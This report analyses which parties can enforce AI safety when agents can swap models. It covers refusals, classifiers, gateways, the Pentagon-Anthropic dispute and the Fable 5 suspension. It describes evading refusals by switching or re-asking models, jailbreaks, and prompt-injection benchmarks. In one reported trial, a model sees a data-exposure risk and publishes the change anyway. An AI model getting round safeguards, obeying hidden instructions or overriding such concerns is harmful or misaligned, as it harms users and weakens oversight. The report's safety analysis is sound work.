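# Where AI Safety Can Be Enforced When Agents Can Switch Models

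## The parts of an AI agent and why the model can be replaced

An AI agent is a system in which software runs a language model in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read the results and choose the next step. A chatbot can tell a traveller which flights leave on Friday, while an agent can look up the flights, compare prices and buy the ticket. The language model is one of several components in an agent, and each may come from a different company.

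Model providers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train language models and serve them to others. They build many of the safeguards against misuse into the model itself or its terms of sale. For example, they train models to decline some requests, which is called refusal, and they set usage policies that contractually limit what customers may use the model for. Neither safeguard does much to stop a user who can take the same request to a different model, and replacing the model inside an agent has become easier since shared interfaces for agents began to spread in late 2024. How much providers can still enforce, and who else could enforce safeguards, depends on how the parts of an agent fit together.

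### The components

The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, holds the context (the text the model receives at each step, including the conversation so far) and passes on tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness with a model inside it. The agent operator is the person or organisation that runs the harness and decides which model, tools and permissions it has. The operator can be a company with thousands of users or a user running the harness on their own laptop.

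Many operators add a gateway, a program that sits between the harness and its models or tools and can route, log, change or block requests. A tool server is a program that offers tools or data to agents. Operators find tool servers in a catalogue called a registry. A registry may also hold skills, which are packaged instructions for doing a task, often with code. An agent's action takes effect at an outside service, such as an airline, a bank or a website.

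This chain doesn't have to include a model provider, because anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers.

### One task from start to finish

A control point is a place in the chain from a user's request to its effect where someone can observe, refuse or stop an action. An ordinary task passes through most of these points. For example, a traveller might ask a travel company's agent to book a weekend in Copenhagen, with flights and a hotel, for under €500.

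Some of the control is exercised before the request. The travel company, as agent operator, needed a tool server that could search flights and found one in a registry. The registry's operator could have vetted that server before listing it, and can still remove it. Branscombe (2026) points out in *The protocol proliferation problem* that control over how agents find services also influences which services they find easily. Once the travel company has installed the server, however, the registry's operator need not learn anything about individual bookings.

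The traveller's message goes to the harness, which adds standing instructions, any stored notes about the traveller and a description of each available tool. The travel company can read all of this and can end the task at this point. If the company uses a gateway, the combined message goes there next, and whoever runs the gateway can record it, remove a passport number, choose which model receives it or block it.

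The model provider then receives the text and runs the model. The provider can scan the request for signs of misuse, and the model can refuse it. The model has no reason to refuse a request for a weekend in Copenhagen, so it returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a flight-search tool and gives the cities and dates. The model does not contact the airline, and nothing happens outside the system until the harness acts on the tool call. Before it does, the travel company's software can check the call against the agent's permissions or ask the traveller to approve it.

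The tool server's operator receives the cities, the dates and any credentials sent with the call, but usually not the conversation that led to it. The operator can reject the call or limit how many calls it accepts. The tool server queries the airline and returns the list of flights to the harness, which adds the list to the context and calls the model again. After several more rounds for the hotel and the budget, the model produces a call that spends money. The airline and the traveller's bank see an order with a name and an amount. Either can decline it, and the bank can require a code from the traveller's phone.

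No single company has to see the whole errand. Each round of the loop is a separate request to a model, and a gateway can send different rounds to different providers. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Adobe's marketing agent already splits work this way, with a cheaper model selecting the relevant context before a larger model receives the prompt. In the Copenhagen example, one provider's model could search for flights and another's could pay for them, and the first provider would not learn that a purchase followed.

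Companies that run the tools an agent calls often cannot tell which model the agent is using. PostHog, a maker of product-analytics software, publishes figures on the agents that call its tool server. For one week in October 2026, PostHog's *MCP leaderboard* attributed 64.8% of tool calls to Anthropic's models, 32.1% to OpenAI's and 2.1% to xAI's, through harnesses that included Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and customers' own programs. The agent reported its own model for 70.8% of calls, the client software supplied the information for 5.3%, and PostHog had no information for 23.9%. A tool server's operator who wanted to admit only agents with approved models would therefore be relying mainly on unverified reports.

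### What the open protocols standardise

Interoperability is the ability of products from different makers to work together through shared interfaces. The most widely used interface of this kind for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Without a shared standard, developers must write a separate adapter for each pairing of application and tool, so ten applications and 200 tools could need 2,000 adapters. If each application and tool implements the same protocol once, only 210 implementations are needed. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a response to this "N × M" problem.

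The Model Context Protocol specification names three parties. The host is the harness, the application that opens the connection. A client is a connector inside the host, and a server is a tool server. Servers can offer tools, which are functions for the model to execute, as well as data to read and message templates. The client fetches the list of tools, and the harness places their descriptions in the model's context. When the model's output contains a tool call, the client sends it to the server in JSON-RPC, a format one program uses to ask another to run a function.

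The model is not involved in this exchange. A flight-search server written for an agent running on Claude receives the same kind of message when the harness runs on Gemini, so the operator can change the model without changing the tools. Xiong and colleagues think policy controls could be applied at the host, where the operator's software handles every call, but they warn that a tool's description does not guarantee that a particular use of the tool is authorised or safe.

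Anthropic released MCP as open source on 25 November 2024, and its rivals adopted it within months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support on 26 March 2025, beginning with the company's toolkit for building agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called the move notable because a competitor had created the standard. Google then announced support for its Gemini models, as Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* reports. By December 2025, adopters included ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the industry body that now hosts MCP. Developers downloaded MCP's software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Download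 counts include automated and repeated installations, so they indicate activity rather than the number of users.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, is an open standard that lets agents built by different parties find each other and delegate tasks. An agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a document that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. The travel company's agent could read a hotel chain's card, hand over the room booking, and receive progress updates and a confirmation. The hotel chain does not have to disclose its agent's plans, tools or prompts. Xiong and colleagues call this opaque execution and note that it makes verification and the assignment of liability harder. The hotel chain could also replace its agent's model without the travel company noticing. A2A has so far spread less widely than MCP. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*,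 found that 5 of 22 AI firms used it.

AGENTS.md is simpler than either. It is a convention for a text file that developers place in a project to instruct coding agents, for example on how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and by December more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Harnesses from rival companies read the same file, so a project's instructions stay in place when a developer changes tools. Xiong and colleagues treat AGENTS.md as a light form of governance. It is weak because the file is only text in the model's context, and a different model may follow it less closely.

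### Sending the same request to another provider

MCP standardises the link between harness and tools. The link between harness and model has become nearly as uniform, though more because providers copied each other than because of a formal standard. A request to any large provider generally contains the name of a model, the conversation so far, and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. The reply contains text, tool calls or both. A gateway can translate one provider's format into another's, and many companies that host models accept the format OpenAI introduced.

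Switching models can then require changing only one line of code, as Marshall describes. OpenRouter, which runs a gateway as a service, offers access to hundreds of models through one integration, its co-founder Alex Atallah says in *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring company Datadog. The chief technology officer of Tetrate, which sells automatic routing, told Marshall's publication, VentureBeat, that some customers no longer mind which model they get and tell the company to "put whatever string you want" in the model setting.

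Reliability is a common reason for this arrangement. In March 2026, Datadog recorded nearly 8.4 million errors caused by customers exceeding a provider's request limit. It recommends gateways partly so that work can continue elsewhere when a provider restricts traffic. The same mechanism matters for safety because an operator can use it to send a request to another model after the first one refuses.

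### What does not carry over

Switching cost is what a user loses in money, time and quality of work by moving to another model or platform. Lock-in occurs when switching costs are high enough to keep users where they are. A shared request format makes it easier to connect to a new model, but doesn't ensure that the new model will do equally good work.

Prompts are the largest part of an agent that may need changing when its model is replaced. Datadog found that system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave and use its tools, made up 69% of the input in its customers' traces. Engineers tune these prompts to one model by trial and error, and the same wording can produce different results with another. Tool calling also varies, so two models given the same description of a flight search tool may differ in when they call it or how they fill in the dates.

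*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured the effect of handing the last turn of a conversation to a different model. It tested every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. Even this one-turn switch produced measurable changes, which depended on which model took over from which. DeepSeek-v3.2 often did worse at answering questions when it continued another model's conversation, while Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Haiku often did better. On a benchmark of instructions that accumulate over several turns, switching mainly disturbed how well models kept to the required format and remembered earlier constraints.

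Fine-tuning, which is further training on a company's own examples, does not carry over to a new model. PayPal's head of AI product told VentureBeat that the company decided to do less fine-tuning because it had to start again with each new model. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that even companies hosting the same open-weight model differed in how their interfaces behaved, how much text they accepted, what they charged and how reliably they ran.

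Memory and payment discourage individuals from switching models. Some participants in the interview study *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with a model because it already had their context. Memory that a provider stores in the user's account does not move to the next model, though notes the operator keeps in its own files can. Subscriptions can have a similar effect. If a monthly fee covers a model only inside the provider's own harness, a user who prefers another harness must pay separately to use the model there.

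Changing the harness may be more disruptive than changing the model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that the harness makes the most severe difference to results and that the choice among leading models matters less. Still, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median enterprise runs three agent-coordination platforms at once, partly to avoid lock-in.

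### How many organisations switch

More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data now use three or more models, and the share using more than six nearly doubled in a year. They tend to add models without retiring old ones. In March 2026, 22% still used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Datadog's customers are more likely to use cloud computing than companies in general, so these figures are probably higher than those for the whole economy.

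Moving an existing application to a new model is less common and much more work. VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past 12 months while keeping the rest of the application. Marshall reports that 47% said yes in October 2026. Of that group, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and 13% needed almost none. So only about 6% of all respondents reported a swap that needed almost no extra engineering. In 45% of the swaps, either performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model.

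Individuals move between AI assistants more freely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 170 active users of AI assistants used an average of 2.83 platforms each, and only 17.6% used just one. The paper presents this as evidence of low switching costs, but its sample was unusually comfortable with technology, and someone who uses three assistants may still find it hard to give up any of them.

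These figures describe people who need a replacement to work as well as the original every day, but not every job is that demanding. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told VentureBeat that he would let a small model finish what a larger one had begun in an open-source coding challenge, but would probably keep the existing model in a production system. Someone who wants one answer that a model has refused is closer to the coding challenge, because they have no application to rework and can tolerate several poor attempts. The difficulty of switching models therefore binds established businesses to a provider's rules more than it binds someone with a single harmful request.

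The other control points depend on the model to varying degrees. In the table, a control point survives if its holder keeps the same power after the operator replaces the agent's model with a different one.

| Control point | Who holds it | Does it survive a change of model? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, usage policy, account suspension | Model provider | No. The new provider's rules apply instead; with an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware, no provider can suspend the account |
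| Harness: permissions, approvals, logs | Agent operator | Yes, but it restrains a user only if someone else runs the harness |
| Gateway | Agent operator, or a company that sells the service | Yes, for requests that pass through it |
| MCP and A2A specifications | The standards body and its maintainers | Yes, though each rule takes effect only where developers implement it |
| AGENTS.md file | Owner of the software project | Partly. The file remains, but the new model may follow it differently |
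| Registry | Registry operator | Yes, for tool servers and skills that operators obtain there |
| Tool server | Tool server's operator | Yes, for actions that need that server |
| Another agent, reached through A2A | That agent's operator | Yes, for the tasks delegated to it |
| Outside service | Airline, bank, website or other business | Yes, for actions that need that service |

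## What a model provider can enforce, and when switching defeats it

A model provider can train its model to refuse, filter requests and answers, forbid uses by contract, close accounts, check who its customers are, and reserve its strongest model for selected organisations. These measures restrain people who use that provider's model. Whether they also prevent a harmful use depends on what other models can do, how often those models refuse, and how hard they are to access.

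### The provider's instruments

A trained refusal applies wherever the model runs, but unusual wording (a jailbreak) can sometimes get around it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone who holds a model's weights (its parameters) can often remove refusals with further training. Retraining may not be necessary. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

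Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Because they are separate from the main model, the provider can improve them without retraining it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Claude Fable 5, released publicly in June 2026, than for any earlier model. As a result, the classifiers sometimes block programmers' ordinary debugging work.

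Providers also search past activity for patterns of misuse and can ban the accounts responsible. Bans are less effective when the provider doesn't know who is behind an account, and stolen keys and resellers weaken them further. Identity checks help, but they may not establish the relevant fact. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not reliably tell a user's nationality in real time, which had large consequences.

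A usage policy can cover uses that no classifier would recognise, since a request to summarise phone records may look the same whether the surveillance behind it is permitted or forbidden. But the provider can enforce the policy only if it finds out about a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Anthropic's usage policy bound the US military only by contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the military used the model. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read them.

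The last instrument is restricted access, where the provider serves a model only to customers it has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos-class model, then released a public version less than three months later. It sold one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept this division in September, making Fable 5.1 generally available and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

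A provider that restricts access to a model doesn't have to recognise every harmful request, because most people cannot send requests. However, this also shuts out many people who would use the model for legitimate work. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access, monitor use, apply classifiers or ban users, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

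### The condition for leverage

If a model refuses a request and the user cannot get around the refusal, the user can give up or take the task to another model. Let *v* be the value to the user of having a particular alternative do the task, after accounting for any loss of quality, and let *c* be the money, time and effort needed to switch to it. The refusal prevents this use of AI only if *v* ≤ *c* for every other available model.

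For example, a user might expect a benefit of 100 from the model that refused and 20 from the best alternative. If switching costs 40, the user would end up 20 worse off than by giving up, so the refusal works. If switching costs 5, the user gains 15 and switches. The original 100 doesn't affect this decision because the refusal has already removed that option, so a much weaker model can still undermine a strong model's refusal. Even then, the refusal cuts the user's gain from 100 to 15.

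Shared standards such as MCP lower the switching cost *c* but don't change the quality of the alternative model, so the effect of lowering *c* from 40 to 5 depends on how good that alternative is.

| Value of the best alternative | When switching costs 40 | When switching costs 5 | Effect of the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | User gives up | User gives up | The refusal works either way |
| 20 | User gives up | User switches | The refusal stops working |
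| 90 | User switches | User switches | The refusal fails either way |

The middle row is the only case where standards decide whether the refusal works. They matter most when a substitute is nearly adequate, so that switching to it is worth a small effort but not a large one. Easier switching doesn't help the user if no other model can do the task, and it doesn't change the outcome if another model does the task almost as well, because the user would have switched even when it was inconvenient.

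In practice, the condition is harder to satisfy than this example suggests, for two reasons. First, many switching costs arise only once, so someone with ten refused tasks, each worth 20 on the alternative model, would incur a cost of 40 to gain 200. Second, operators whose gateway already connects to several models have incurred most of the cost before any task is refused.

### The weakest link

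Switching models doesn't help a user if the new model also refuses, so with several providers the relevant figure is the chance that at least one complies. If three models each independently refuse a harmful request 95% of the time, the chance that all three refuse is 0.95³, or about 86%. The chance that at least one complies is therefore about 14%, compared with 5% for a single model.

If a fourth model refuses only half the time, the chance that at least one of the four complies rises to about 57%. The three strict providers can do little about this by themselves. Raising all their refusal rates from 95% to 99% would lower that chance only to 51%. If the lenient provider matched their original 95% instead, it would fall to 19%.

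The assumption of independence is a simplification. Developers train models on overlapping data and prohibit many of the same things, so when one model refuses a request, the next is more likely to refuse it too. The lenient model has the largest effect on the result however much the refusals overlap. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance that at least one of the three strict models complies would be 5%, and adding the lenient model would raise it to 50%. If no two models ever complied on the same occasion, the figures would be 15% and 65%.

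These figures are also based on one attempt at each model. Someone who rephrases the request, tries again, or already knows which model is lenient has better odds. However, the calculation counts any compliance as a success, even if the model that complies cannot do the work.

### Frontier models are not yet interchangeable

A provider with the best model can have leverage on the hardest tasks because substitutes fail at them. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models beat the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra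 Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an infrastructure fault.

GPT-5.6 Sol is almost useless to an attacker who needs that level of skill, so a refusal by Astra would still be effective even if switching took no money or effort. But the test overstates what an ordinary customer could do with Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Those limits matter less for comparing the models, since Sol failed on the same range.

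The gap is narrower on other tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%. On the hard challenges, Astra solved 39% and Sol 17%, and neither model solved any in the top category. Since Sol solved some of the hard challenges, an attacker with several possible targets might succeed with the weaker model.

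A lead over other closed models can also be short. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, an earlier 32-step AISI range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI also dates to April, was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

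Open-weight models take longer to catch up. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On the longer ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

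Price does little to discourage this kind of switch. A long range run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

OODA Loop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* argues that restricting access to such models can only be a temporary solution. AISI's figures support that view, but a delay of several months is still useful if defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses. Restricted programmes such as Glasswing give them the stronger model for that purpose. The delay does not prevent misuse that older models already make possible, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email.

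### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense refused to accept two limits in Anthropic's usage policy. Claude was then the only model in the military's classified systems, where it was available through the software company Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available in unclassified systems, and that their makers had lifted the usual safeguards for the military.

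Anthropic had also loosened its terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its military policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

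Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and said that the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats imply different views of the alternatives, because a government has little reason to compel a supplier that it can easily replace.

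Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth made a formal risk determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for its classified networks (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). A New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald says the companies accepted "any lawful use", the standard Anthropic had resisted, but it does not list Oracle among them. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that relying on any one partner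 was irresponsible and that the department had sought both open-source and proprietary models. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the department's general AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

Replacing Claude still took more than seven months. In September, Defense Department officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean account of the report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The department missed its end-of-August target because several systems contained Claude, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

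The switching cost was therefore high, but the department switched anyway. Anthropic could refuse to allow two uses of its own model, but it could not stop the department from buying other models on terms that allowed more uses. This does not show that the department has used any model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The courts have disagreed about the penalties. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and set aside a designation made under one procurement law. It found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models once they were in a national security system. It also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

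On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny sets out the reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not keep using an old version forever. They also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

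Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and risking designation. If the ruling stands, a provider considering similar limits must expect to lose more than one contract, so several providers are less likely to keep such limits at the same time.

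On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

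Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what followed. Amazon shared its report with administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies also called officials. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

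The suspension also reached customers who used Fable 5 through other companies' services, since those companies could not supply a model that its provider had withdrawn. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel, which runs a gateway to many models, cut off Fable 5 for all its users.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available, so customers could stay with Anthropic and use a weaker model. There seem to be no public figures on how many did so and how many went to a competitor. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected businesses to find every tool that called the suspended models and disable or reroute it. It also advised them to check their data-handling rules, promises to customers and testing requirements before choosing a substitute, which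 makes switching more work for a careful business.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the suspension prevented anything. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. By the leverage condition, removing Fable 5 did not prevent the use described in Amazon's report. But an administration official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar set by Mythos. The official's concern makes more sense if a later bypass might have exposed abilities that no substitute had, though Anthropic said Amazon's method had exposed no such abilities.

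Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Access through the large cloud companies was to follow.

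Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One criterion is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. A jailbreak scores low on this criterion if existing tools can do the same work. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak enables, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

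## Experiments on swapping the model or the harness

A company that changes the model inside its agent usually keeps the harness, along with its instructions, tools and permission settings. Whether the agent stays as safe depends on how much of its safety came from the model. Researchers can measure this by running several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. If a model fails about equally often in every harness, the agent's safety comes mostly from the model, and an operator who switches models could lose it. If failure rates depend mainly on the harness, the agent should keep most of its safety after the switch.

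Several groups ran experiments in 2026 that swapped the model or the harness. The choice of model mattered in all of them, while the harness made little difference in some and a very large difference in others.

### Mistakes during ordinary tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or replying to a clinic about an appointment. The researchers based the tasks on more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants. The agents could still do harm, for example by recommending that the user pay a freight charge twice or by revealing a private calendar entry in a reply. The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi), leaving out one pairing that would have required changes to the harness. Each remaining pairing attempted every task three times at each of three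 levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 trials.

A trial counted as a safety failure if the agent broke at least one of the task's safety criteria, which an AI judge checked on most tasks. Failure rates by model ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average rates by harness ranged only from 14.5% for Codex to 17.5% for Claude Code. Model choice explained 75.5% of the variation in failure rates, and harness choice explained 4.7%. The gap between harnesses came mostly from trials in which the agent left no files and failed every criterion. Without those trials, all five harness averages were between 14.3% and 14.7%.

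Many of these failures were omissions. In one task, the agent had to make sure someone would collect a child from school. It failed in 79.5% of trials, and an answer that never mentioned the child counted as a failure. The measure also counts minor slips and serious harms equally. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions, they agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures it recorded. ShellBench is therefore better evidence of how careful agents are than of how well they resist misuse.

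### Dangers hidden in the work

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 tasks that each contained a specific danger. In some tasks, the user's request included a harmful step. In others, the danger was in material the agent came across while working, such as a project file with hostile instructions. Programs checked whether the harm had occurred, for example whether a fake password had reached an outside server.

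An agent can look safe because it can't do the task. To rule this out, the researchers paired each task with a harmless one that required similar work, and counted the original task only if the agent completed the harmless one in all four attempts. Their attack success rate is the share of the remaining tasks on which the agent caused harm at least once in four attempts, so it is higher than the chance of harm on a single attempt. They tested 11 models and five harnesses in 51 pairings, for 86,496 trials in total.

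Equally capable models differed greatly in safety. In Codex, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of the harmless twins, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of the tasks that counted and GPT-5.6 Sol on 63.6%. An operator who replaced Qwen3.8-Max with GPT-5.6 Sol might see no change in ordinary work and so not notice that the agent had become much less safe.

Changing the harness could have just as large an effect. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed 96.2% of the twins in both Codex and Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, but its attack success rate was 77.0% in Codex and 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent. Feng and colleagues found that the harness mattered more for stronger models. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, caused harm on at least 89% of tasks in every harness, so switching harnesses could not raise that rate much.

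The harness's standing instructions may be part of the explanation. Codex tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi give no such instruction. In one Codex trial, a user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download customer-support files without logging in. In its reasoning, the model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered stopping. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously, made the change and published it. In another Codex trial, Kimi-K3 stopped.

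These transcripts suggest a cause, but the researchers did not test it by removing the instruction. The suggested cause also can't explain the whole pattern, because Kimi-K3's attack success rate was only 4 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3's was 48.6 points higher.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found similarly large differences using 128 cases in which an attacker hid instructions in files, messages or settings. It tested six models and three harnesses in 14 pairings. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, carried out the attacker's aim in 54.7% of trials in OpenClaw and 12.6% in Nanobot, although it completed more than 90% of the legitimate tasks in both. Of the four models tested in all three harnesses, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. Recognizing a risk often did not prevent the attack. In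 OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 identified a risk in 97.9% of trials, but the attack succeeded in 31.2%.

V³AST-Bench provides little evidence of how well a harness can restrain a model, because the researchers switched off much of the harnesses' protection. Claude Code skipped its permission checks, and Codex ran without approvals or its built-in sandbox, which normally limits what the agent's commands can reach. The differences between harnesses therefore come mainly from how their instructions and tools affect the model's choices. An operator who turns the protections on could get a different result.

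### Plainly harmful requests

In the experiments above, most of the harm came from mistakes or from dangers in legitimate work. For *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) instead sent 50 openly harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models. They tested each model alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific research. They sent each request three times and counted it as a success for the user if AI judges found at least one answer harmful.

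Some harnesses greatly weakened the model's safeguards, even when the researchers did not disguise the requests. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of requests on its own, but to 20%, 24% and 72% in three of the harnesses. The rate stayed at 2% in a fourth, STELLA, so a scientific harness does not necessarily make a model less safe.

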